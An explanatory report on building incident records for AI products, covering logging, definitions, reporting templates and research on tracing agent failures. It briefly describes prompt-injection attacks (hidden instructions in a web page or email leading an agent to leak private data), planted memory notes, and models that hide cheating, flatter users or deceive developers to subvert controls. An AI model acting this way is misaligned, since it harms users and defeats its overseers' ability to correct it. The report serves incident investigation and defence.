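# Incident records for AI-enabled products

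## What an incident record is and what it contains

An incident record is the file a company builds when a product containing artificial intelligence causes harm or nearly does. The product may be a self-driving car, a medical device, a chatbot or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or placing orders). The file covers a single event, from the first sign of trouble until someone has checked that the fix works. Responders use it during the emergency to track what they have tried. Later readers are more likely to be managers, regulators, insurers and lawyers.

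An incident record should be judged by how well it serves the people who read it later. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer chatbot on a language model from an outside developer, and in March the chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. In September the customer's lawyer writes to the company, which has to answer five questions: what happened, who knew what and when, what the staff did, whom they told, and what has changed since. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the engineer on duty may have left. Everyone who remains knows the outcome, which makes it hard to remember accurately what seemed likely at the time.

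### Four things people mistake for the record

An incident record most closely resembles the system's log, the data a system writes automatically as it runs, such as inputs, outputs and tool calls (an agent's requests to other software). The pharmacy's log would hold the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, with times, but not the manager's decision on Friday to leave the chatbot running over the weekend. Logs mostly cover the technical context of a failure (what users typed, what agents did, which permissions changed), rather than its organisational context (safeguards, oversight, approvals). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and argues that companies should preserve both.

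A support ticket opens with a customer's complaint and closes when the customer stops complaining. Tickets matter because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. But a ticket tracks one customer's complaint, while an incident record tracks the failure behind it. If forty customers complain about the same bad advice from a pharmacy's chatbot, the pharmacy has forty tickets, and staff can close them all with an apology without learning why the chatbot gave that advice.

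A regulator's form is an extract from the incident record, usually an early one, written for an outside authority. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes reporting as a formal, generally one-way notice of an event that meets set criteria. It warns that some deadlines assume a finished root-cause analysis, a structured search for the conditions that made the incident possible. It argues that such deadlines either produce premature, unreliable reports or overburden the people who write them.

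The form is also narrow by design. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common format for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It keeps 29 of 88 candidate criteria, and seven of the 29 are mandatory. The OECD's examples of mandatory criteria are a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to it. The framework gives no specific guidance on corrective action. A company could fill in those four fields accurately without recording who made which decisions.

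A post-mortem is a written review of an incident, its causes and the changes that should follow. Its writers have the benefit of hindsight and choose what to include. They draw on the incident record, which stays open after the post-mortem is finished because somebody still has to show that the company made the changes.

### The seven parts

None of the record's seven parts is specific to AI. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, covers much the same material under other headings.

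Event facts cover what the system did, to whom, when, and in which version and configuration. Which facts best explain a failure is a research question. First accounts are often wrong, so the reporting template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues has the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, a practice worth adopting inside the company.

The decision log lists what responders decided and when, who decided, what they knew and which options they rejected. It lets later readers judge each decision by what responders knew at the time. Nelson and colleagues note that every response strategy has trade-offs. For example, watching an intruder for longer yields more evidence but delays the return to normal service. The system's log doesn't record rejected options, so if the decision log omits them too, a hard choice can look like an oversight.

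Communications show whether the company told each audience what it knew at the time. Nelson and colleagues sort them into four kinds: coordination among the responders, formal notification of affected people and authorities, public statements, and sharing of threat information with other organisations, which is usually voluntary. The original messages belong in the file, with the times they were sent, because a summary written months later would obscure the discrepancies a reader is looking for.

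Containment means the steps that stop the harm from continuing or spreading, such as switching off a feature. The record has to show when the harm stopped and how anyone knows. It should also say how long each measure is meant to stay in place. In Nelson and colleagues' examples, an emergency workaround may have to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Either can become permanent by accident if nobody writes down its end date.

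The recovery part of an incident record covers the product's return to service after checks. It records why the product was judged safe again, which tests supported that judgment and who approved the restart. For AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) makes the check a separate practice, saying that a developer should verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the US government's current term for AI.

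Escalation means passing the incident to someone with more authority, inside the company or at a regulator. Escalation entries record when people with the power to stop the product learned of the problem. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" to mean adding resources or time, and "elevation" to mean bringing in higher management. A company that borrows a cybersecurity template may end up with both senses of "escalation" in one file.

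A corrective action is a change that removes a cause of the incident, such as adding a dosage check that the chatbot cannot bypass. Compensating the customer is not a corrective action, because it only repairs an effect. The entry needs an owner, a deadline and, later, evidence that the change works.

### How the record fills up

An incident runs through five stages, and each feeds particular parts of the file.

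| Stage | What responders do | Parts of the record it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice a signal from a monitor, an employee or a customer | Event facts |
| Triage | Confirm that the incident is real, estimate its severity and urgency, assign people | Event facts, decision log, escalation |
| Containment | Stop the harm from continuing or spreading | Containment, decision log, communications |
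| Recovery | Test the product and return it to service | Recovery, decision log, communications |
| Review | Look for causes and assign changes | Corrective action, plus corrections to the event facts |

In practice, the stages can overlap. NIST's earlier guide, from 2012, drew them as a circle, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues write that this was realistic when responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they want lessons shared as soon as someone identifies them. The first corrective-action entry may therefore be made on the first day, and escalation can happen at any point. NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work slightly differently, into prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparation determines whether there will be logs to put in an incident file, though it adds nothing to any single file itself.

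The European Commission's reporting template has fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues object that it doesn't define them, so "end" could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A useful record includes both dates, because they can differ. Engineers might correct the pharmacy chatbot on Tuesday, while a customer who read its answer on Monday keeps taking the wrong dose all week.

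### Where older product files fall short

Traditional product-safety files are designed for physical objects. When a ladder snaps, the investigator keeps the broken rung, reads the serial number and tests other ladders from the same batch. The Commission's template still partly reflects this approach, with space for a serial or batch number alongside software and firmware versions. The approach works in part for a self-driving car, since there is a vehicle to impound, but hardly at all for a chatbot.

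After an AI model gives a dangerous dosage, the remaining evidence is text, plus whatever the company saved about the system's state at that moment. There may be no broken part to keep, since the same model answered thousands of other questions acceptably and is probably still running.

An investigator also can't count on reproducing the fault. Language models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer once in a hundred tries, an investigator who repeats the question 100 times would still see only safe answers about 37% of the time (0.99^100, assuming the tries are independent). A re-test that produces only safe answers therefore does little to refute the customer, and the original output is evidence that can't be regenerated on demand.

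The product can also change while its name and appearance stay the same. A company can swap the model, edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), adjust a safety filter or give an agent a new tool. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a complete, time-stamped history of such changes, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the approvals for each deployment. Without that history, an investigator in September cannot tell which version of the chatbot a March complaint refers to.

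No single company holds all the evidence, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see every potential sign of harm. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, while a deployer uses the system in its own work or service. One firm can be both, and the law makes finer distinctions than these. In the example, the model's developer is a provider and the pharmacy is a deployer. The pharmacy has the complaint, the customer's identity and its own system prompt. The developer knows which model version answered, and it may have heard of the same fault from other deployers.

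Two parties who know of the same event tend to know different things about it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give an example from US records of aircraft striking wildlife, where air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had already filed. For AI products, the practical solution is the contract between provider and deployer. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use it to settle who is responsible for what in a response, how information flows and who may act on whose behalf. After an incident, the two sides may have opposing interests and little reason to agree.

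### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A company first has to decide which events to record. The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, whose experts and government delegates deliberated for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use (including misuse) or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm can be to people's physical or mental health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident.

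A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The double dose is an incident if the pharmacy's customer takes it and falls ill, and a near miss if a pharmacist catches the error at the counter. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards.

Wei and Heim class near misses as incidents. In their scheme, a hazard is a condition of the system, such as the chatbot's tendency to get doses wrong. When the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard becomes a situation, which can produce either a near miss or a harm event, and both count as incidents. The pharmacist catching a wrong dose is therefore an incident in their scheme but a hazard in the other vocabulary, so two companies could publish very different totals for identical events.

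Other definitions also differ on whether harm must have occurred, as the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues shows. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, includes near harms. The EU AI Act's "serious incident", which triggers a duty to report, requires actual harm, as does most of the definition in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. Their definition does not depend on harm.

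| Source and term | Does an event without harm count? |
|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda, for the OECD: AI incident | No, it is an AI hazard |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | No |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Only in one of four categories, where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls and so raises catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Database: AI incident | Yes, as a near harm |
| Wei and Heim: incident | Yes, as a near miss |
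| Nelson and colleagues: cybersecurity incident | Yes, if the danger is imminent or the event violates security policy |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | Yes, the breach of limits is enough |

The main argument for a narrow definition is that too many reports would make the serious cases harder to spot. The Frontier Model Forum argues this about broad reporting duties, and it would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. A less prominent concern is candour. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine report less. An internal record has to serve both, and staff may hesitate to write down a mistake that hurt nobody.

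These are good reasons to limit what a company must send to a regulator, but weaker reasons to limit what it records for itself. The pharmacy will usually learn what its chatbot answered before it learns whether the customer swallowed the tablets. If it waits for confirmed harm before opening a record, it may lose the output, the configuration and its record of the first day's decisions. The broad trigger, which includes near misses, is therefore the sensible one.

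## Analyses of which facts explain an AI failure

A company has to decide what to save before it knows what went wrong. One way to choose is to list the possible causes and identify the facts that would distinguish them. For example, if a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, it may have relied on an incorrect document or misread a correct one. The customer sees the same answer in both cases, and the only way to tell which happened is to check the document, so the record should include it.

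Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply this method to AI agents. They borrow from human factors research, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Aviation investigators use a scheme called HFACS to sort these causes into four levels, from the organisation's processes down to the unsafe act. Ezell and colleagues replace the pilot with the AI agent and use three levels.

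### System, context and cognition

System factors are flaws in the product that are present whoever is using it. Ezell and colleagues name four places to look for them: the training data (including people's ratings of the model's answers), the training method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's input and passes its requests to other software. One such flaw can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

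Contextual factors are specific to the occasion and include how the user framed the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that bases its advice on each customer's order history. The order system limits how often the agent can query it, so the agent sometimes can't see the history and gives generic advice instead. An engineer couldn't find this cause by examining only the model.

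Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent used the material it had. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and illustrate each with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. The agent might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), or fail to realise that subscribers need to be billed every month (understanding). It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). These labels describe observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues say they don't assume the agent has a human-like mind.

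An incident usually has causes at more than one level. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it is a system factor. One team could block the page while another improves the filter. An incident record with a single "cause" field would omit one of these factors, so it should allow several causes, each with its own evidence.

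### The information that tests each cause

Ezell and colleagues match these causes to three kinds of information. The first is activity logs, which should cover every component of the product, not just the model. If a filter sits between the model and the customer, investigators need separate logs to tell whether the model wrote the bad text or the filter garbled it.

Investigators use system documentation and access to establish what the product was like on the day of the failure and how it had changed. Change logs matter most because they show whether an update came shortly before the failure. Investigators may also need to run the same version again with the same settings. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine the scaffolding code or the model's internals, either on the developer's premises or through a secured connection.

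Tool information covers details missing from the logs. For example, when an agent operates a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which won't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The state of a tool can also matter, such as what was in a shopping cart before the agent used it.

Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues divide it into what a company includes in its report and what it keeps in case an investigator asks for it.

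| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as temperature (how random the model's word choice is) | Training data and methods, test results, change logs, and a secure way to examine the system |
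| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, powers, instructions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The right-hand column matters more for a company's own incident record, and its material is the most likely to disappear. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, within the limits of privacy law, and extending that period when an investigation begins. They also recommend a longer initial period in risky settings, such as agents that help people with financial decisions. They note that Anthropic, a large AI developer, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, a pharmacy that relied on its developer's copy would lose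 the March conversation months before the lawyer's letter arrived in September.

The scheme also marks which items help identify which level of cause. For example, change logs help identify system factors, and the user's prompt helps identify contextual ones. Reasoning traces, which some models write out before they answer, help at all three levels. The scheme treats outside text, such as a web page the agent read, as evidence of contextual factors only. This is too narrow, because the text is also needed to show that the model misread it.

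### Incidents that unfold over many steps

A chatbot's failure may involve only one question and one answer, but an agent's failure can build up over hundreds of steps, and the step that caused it may come long before anyone notices. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an incident as a trajectory, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on the surroundings that leads to the harmful state. The paper covers security incidents, in which somebody attacks the agent, and draws on input from 23 experts in universities and industry.

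Pustozerova and colleagues want the record to include the agent's context, meaning all the text available to the model, at each point in the agent's trajectory. They recommend storing the full context in a form that resists tampering, because an attacker's text may be in the context only briefly and leave no trace afterwards.

Incident records should include a history of changes to an agent's memory. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a false note that an attacker plants on Monday may cause no harm until Friday. Friday's log would show the agent consulting its notes as it should, so an investigator could trace the failure back to Monday only through the history of changes. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number for material that never changes, but want a full copy of anything the agent can edit.

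They also separate the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy an agent actually exercised. In their example, an agent writes code that exposes private data. In one version, a person presses "approve" before the code goes live. In another, the user has authorised the agent to work continuously without review. An investigator needs both facts to tell whether a control failed, because the agent went ahead without a required approval, or was missing, because the design never required one. The company would have a different problem to fix in each case. For the same reason, the record should show which tools the agent could have used and which it did use.

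Ezell and colleagues already cover much of this. Pustozerova and colleagues add three kinds of facts: reads and writes to memory, how agents in a group are organised and communicate, and the chain of delegation, meaning who or what gave the agent its orders and whose permissions it was using. The chain of delegation lets an investigator tell whether the agent received a bad instruction or responded badly to a good one.

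Their list includes the authentication tokens an agent used. These work much like passwords, so storing valid tokens in an incident record would be a security risk. An identifier for each token would usually be enough. Pustozerova and colleagues raise a related worry, that an attacker might provoke an incident just to force confidential information into the resulting report. They leave open how to document autonomy, how long before and after an event to keep logs, and which fields should be compulsory.

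An incident record for a pharmacy chatbot needs little of this information if the chatbot only answers questions, but most of it if the chatbot can also reorder prescriptions and remember customers between visits.

### Three reporting templates compared

Other researchers start with the form a company would fill in. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes combining fields from existing AI databases and policy documents with fields from seven reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Perset and colleagues built the OECD framework from the ten criteria that appear in at least three of four existing frameworks, plus 19 more that they considered essential. Sidhu and colleagues based their template on five principles, including precise wording and a machine-readable format.

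The first eight rows below show what all three include, and the remaining rows show fields that only one has.

| Field | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Yes | Required | Required |
| Who was affected | Yes | Optional | Required |
| Severity or scale | Yes, seven factors | Severity required, figures optional | Figures optional |
| Suspected cause, or link to the AI system | Yes | Required | Required |
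| Start date | Yes, if applicable | Optional | Required, but can be "unknown" |
| System's purpose or task | Yes | Optional | Required |
| Identity of the system | Through its documentation | Name and version optional | Name and version required |
| Who is reporting | If relevant | Required | Required |
| Whether the harm can be undone | Yes | No | No |
| Whether people could challenge the output or opt out | Yes | No | No |
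| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | Optional | No |
| Licence terms of the system | No | Optional | No |
| Date of detection | No | No | Required, but can be "unknown" |

The overlap mostly covers the type of harm, its severity and who was harmed. This helps a regulator count incidents and identify the serious ones, but it is much less useful for finding a cause. Under the OECD framework, a company can submit a complete report without saying which version of the system failed. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want more information about causes from organisations with privileged access.

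None of the three has a dedicated field for the user's exact words, the text the system looked up or the output it gave. Perset and colleagues do require supporting material, which could include all of these, but a news article would also satisfy the requirement. They include a field for faults in training data but none for faults in documents the system consults while it runs, which is where many company chatbots get their facts. Their autonomy field records the maximum level the system can have, so it doesn't capture what the agent actually did in the incident.

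The omissions look deliberate in at least one case. In separate logging guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues say companies should record inputs, outputs, version identifiers and configuration. Like Ezell and colleagues, they appear to assume that an outside body needs a summary and that the evidence stays with the company. A company that uses a reporting template as its checklist for what to save will therefore save too little.

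Two features are still worth copying into an internal record. Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to describe what the system visibly did and to put causal explanations in a separate section, so that an early theory is less likely to influence the description. Dixon and Frase ask which safeguards were in place beforehand, which lets an investigator distinguish a safeguard that failed from one that never existed. Transport and healthcare systems record this information more rigorously than the AI databases do.

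### The pharmacy example in detail

In this invented case, a pharmacy sells a painkiller that used to come in 250 mg tablets, with a dose of two, and now comes in 500 mg tablets, with a dose of one. Its chatbot answers questions using a document index, which is a searchable store of leaflets. The software picks passages from the index and adds them to the model's input. Early on Monday, staff update the index. On Tuesday morning, a customer phones to say that the chatbot told her to take two of the new tablets and that she spent the night in hospital.

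The staff can think of several explanations. The developer may have changed the model, or a colleague may have edited the system prompt. The customer may have asked an unclear question or misread a correct answer. The index may have supplied the wrong leaflet, or the model may have misread the right one. Each event fact below rules out at least one of these explanations.

| Event fact | Entry in the record | What it rules out |
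|---|---|---|
| Times | Index update Monday 02:10; answer Monday 18:42; tablets taken about 19:00 (customer's estimate); complaint Tuesday 08:15 | Anything that changed after 18:42 on Monday |
| Versions | Model and system prompt unchanged since 2 February (developer confirms the model); index went from version 40 to 41 | A recent change to the model or system prompt |
| Prompt | "How many of the new 500 mg tablets can I take at once?" | An unclear question, or a question about the old tablets |
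| Retrieved text | A withdrawn leaflet for the 250 mg tablets, with a dose of two | The model misreading the correct leaflet |
| Output | "You can take two 500 mg tablets at once." | The customer misreading a correct answer |
| User action | Took two tablets, once, after reading the answer (customer's account) | An overdose unconnected with the chatbot |
| Harm | One night under observation; blood test shows about twice the expected level of the painkiller | An unrelated illness |
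| Others exposed | 20 customers, including this one, asked for the dose of the new tablets and triggered the same leaflet; 12 got the double dose, and 8 got a warning that the leaflet covered a different strength | The leaflet as the whole explanation |

Two causes remain. The update put a withdrawn leaflet back into the index, which Ezell and colleagues would class as outdated information, a contextual factor. The model also failed to detect that the leaflet and the question gave different strengths, which they would class as an observation error. The last row supports the second cause, since the model detected the mismatch in eight of 20 conversations. Without that row, the staff would probably remove the leaflet and close the file, leaving the chatbot just as likely to make the same mistake with the next outdated document.

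Losing the retrieved text would do more damage. The staff would know only that an update came on Monday morning and a bad answer on Monday evening, which suggests a connection but proves little. The developer could reasonably blame the index and the pharmacy the model.

Saved versions also let the staff test the explanation by asking the same question again with index 40 in place of index 41 and everything else unchanged. If the update made no difference, the double dose should still appear about 60% of the time, and the chance of ten safe answers in a row would be about 1 in 9,500 (0.4^10, assuming the tries are independent). Ten tries would be much less informative for a fault that appears once in a hundred.

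### Evidence that investigators need these fields

The lists in this section are based more on argument than on trials. Ezell and colleagues reason from accident research, and their case study of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses only public information. Researchers showed that instructions hidden in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data, and Microsoft then fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues can't tell from the public information whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a genuine request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They list the logs, reasoning traces and change logs that would help determine which happened.

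The case is good evidence that public information is too limited for a diagnosis, but it doesn't establish that fuller information would have been enough. Another of the paper's examples suggests that it sometimes isn't. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had its training records, its logs and the model itself, but it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. For flaws that arise in training, the obstacle may be a lack of scientific understanding rather than missing records.

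Reasoning traces are the most doubtful item on the list because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process behind its answer. They also cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide its cheating. Investigators can use a trace to find a possible explanation, but they should confirm it using the inputs and outputs.

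The other lists are based on different kinds of evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues offer expert judgment, and state that contributors don't necessarily endorse every part of the paper. Perset and colleagues chose their core criteria by how often existing frameworks use them, which shows what people already collect, not which facts help explain a failure. They call on national authorities to test the criteria. Dixon and Frase's list has the closest link to real investigations, because some of its fields come from sectors that routinely investigate accidents, but it is an assumption that those fields work equally well for AI. Dixon and Frase also doubt that any form is enough by itself, and recommend an independent agency to uncover facts that may not be apparent at the time of reporting, such as how far users had come to rely on the system.

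Sidhu et al. and Pustozerova et al. both point out that there is also no agreement on what the reports are for. A report field that doesn't help find causes may still be valuable for counting incidents or settling liability.

A direct test of which fields matter would give investigators files on failures with known causes, with different fields missing, and count how often they identify the right cause. Experiments on whether logs reveal causes come close to this. In the meantime, a company can judge a field by whether it would help distinguish between two possible explanations. Versions, prompts, retrieved text and outputs clearly do, because some explanations are impossible to tell apart without them, but licence terms usually don't. On the first day, when time is short and some of the evidence may be about to expire, the company should save the fields that help and leave the rest until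 a form requires them.

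## Experiments on reconstructing a failure from its logs

Several research groups have run experiments close to this test. Experts mark the step that went wrong in runs where AI agents failed a task, and a language model then tries to find that step in the log. The investigator is a machine, and most of the incidents are failed benchmark tasks rather than injuries or financial losses.

### Finding the step that went wrong

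For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents share a task. They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the logs, just under half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

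The language model GPT-4o was much better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than at identifying the step. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. Its best score for the exact step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy on the exact step fell to almost zero.

Scores on the same failures rose sharply in 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 with a simple prompt and no special tools. The highest scores come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method maps which later steps used the results of earlier ones. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of films at step 12, another agent misreads it at step 16, and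 the wrong answer appears at step 19, which the map traces back to step 16. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network trained on the internal signals of a model as it reads the log.

| Study | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, newer models | Natural, short runs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
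| Zheng and colleagues, newer models | Natural, long runs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Jin and colleagues | Natural, short and long runs | Not reported | 45% and 33% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 natural failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 runs with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | 1,251 runs with planted errors | Not reported | 91.4% |

The long-run figures from Zheng and colleagues differ in steps of 3.6 points, which implies a test set of only 28 runs. Small differences between models on that set therefore mean little.

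Planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, so the high scores in the last two rows don't show that the problem is solved. Researchers plant an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, which leaves detectable traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word-based classifier that saw one step's reasoning at a time and knew nothing about the task. It identified the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs in the two systems that record reasoning. On a separate set of 55 natural failures, a similar classifier found only 20%, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. Xu and Gao tested neither DeFA nor ReCast, but given their results, scores on natural failures are the better guide to a real incident. The best methods find the exact step in about half of natural failures.

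Even people can disagree about which step in a failure was faulty. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with software backgrounds independently examined 536 failures of web-browsing agents, and all three chose the same step in 74% of them. An incident record that lists a single faulty step should therefore also list who chose it and what the alternatives were.

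### How much each part of the log helps

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of logging fields. The researchers recorded 220 failures in full, then hid parts of the log from the model looking for the error.

| What the model could read | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system description (task, agents' settings, design) | 57% | 23% |
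| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Diagnosis suffered most when the logs lacked the agents' inputs. A company that saves only what its agents wrote, and not what they read, may still learn which component failed but will often blame the wrong step. Chen and colleagues also let the investigating model rerun the failed system from a suspect step with changes, which raised its score for identifying the exact step from 30% to 33%, a small gain compared with the one from complete logs.

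Reconstructing a failure also depends on the links between log entries. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. In one, an agent reads a bill, sends money to the account number on it, and notes that it relied on "in-3". The note doesn't show that "in-3" means the bill, because only a separate table links such labels to documents. Yun and colleagues withheld the table and asked a Claude Sonnet model which source the agent had cited. In 28 of the cases, the evidence didn't settle the answer. The model still named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those guesses were right.

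A lucky guess is a problem in an investigation because nobody can tell it from a finding. If the pharmacy's agent labels its sources, the company should save the table that explains the labels, which costs almost nothing. It should also require any AI tool that reads the log to cite the entry that supports each claim.

### Why a rerun may not repeat the failure

Rerunning the same prompt can give a different answer even with the temperature set to zero. That setting should remove the randomness, because the model then always picks the highest-scoring next word.

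Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20. The result is 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first, then adding 0.1, gives 0.1.

Batching also contributes to the varying answers. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers for each request. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause in September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A tiny difference in a score occasionally changes which word ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. The pharmacy customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

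To measure the effect, the lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *The Unseen Variable*, an article about the work. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the fix slows the model down by an average of 34% in LMSYS's version and 61.5% in the lab's.

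Installing the fix after an incident doesn't recover the original answer. The reruns will agree with each other, but the customer's answer came from a batch that nobody recorded, and it may have been one of the other 79 answers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore recommends saving the model's output and playing it back rather than recomputing it. Playback and recomputation need different material.

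| Approach | What the company must save |
|---|---|
| Compute the model's answers again | The exact model, its full input, its settings and random seed, the serving software and hardware; the batch-size fix must already have been running |
| Play back the saved answers and rerun everything else | Every model and tool response in order, the agent software and its settings, the starting state of files and databases, the state of any random-number generator, the clock |

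A deployer that rents a model over the internet can rarely do the first, but it can do the second with little added delay. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, measured 23 microseconds of extra time per recorded call, less than 0.01% of the time a typical model call takes. Their tool can also replay an old incident against new code to check whether a corrective action prevents it. This worked on all six incidents they tried, though with simulated model calls.

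Playback can still fail because of details that few people would think to log. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran agent-written code from 71 failed runs in a set of simulated apps. With the documented settings restored, 42 runs matched the original. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset were only in printed text, but in one pair of runs the same request got the same response and changed the database differently, which a log of requests and responses would have missed.

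*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports similar trouble with coding agents. Of 94 runs, 70 replayed exactly. Most of the others failed to do so because of commands that print something different each time, such as a random token.

### What repeated reruns can show

Luan and colleagues measured how often a failure returns when nobody fixes anything. They ran each of their 536 failed tasks three more times at temperature zero. The same failure came back in 68% of the reruns, but only 41% of the tasks failed the same way in all three. When they played back the log up to a chosen step and let the agents continue from there, these figures rose to 81% and 52%.

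One clean rerun after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, since nearly a third of the reruns did not reproduce the original failure even without a repair. To be 95% confident that a fault now appears in fewer than 1% of conversations, the pharmacy would need 299 safe answers in a row, assuming the reruns are independent (0.99^299 is just under 5%).

Reruns can also test a suspected cause by comparing the failure rate with and without it. *DoVer* (2025) treats any cause inferred only from reading a log as an untested hypothesis. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) would make such testing a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of an item in its history would have to freeze the run at that point, remove or replace the item, and continue the run several times, or use a method already validated by such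 tests.

The standard works well for common faults but is hard to meet for rare ones. Yun and colleagues applied it to one suspicious transfer in their simulated bank, rerunning the case twice with the suspect text and twice without it. The transfer didn't recur in any of the four reruns, so they learned nothing about its cause.

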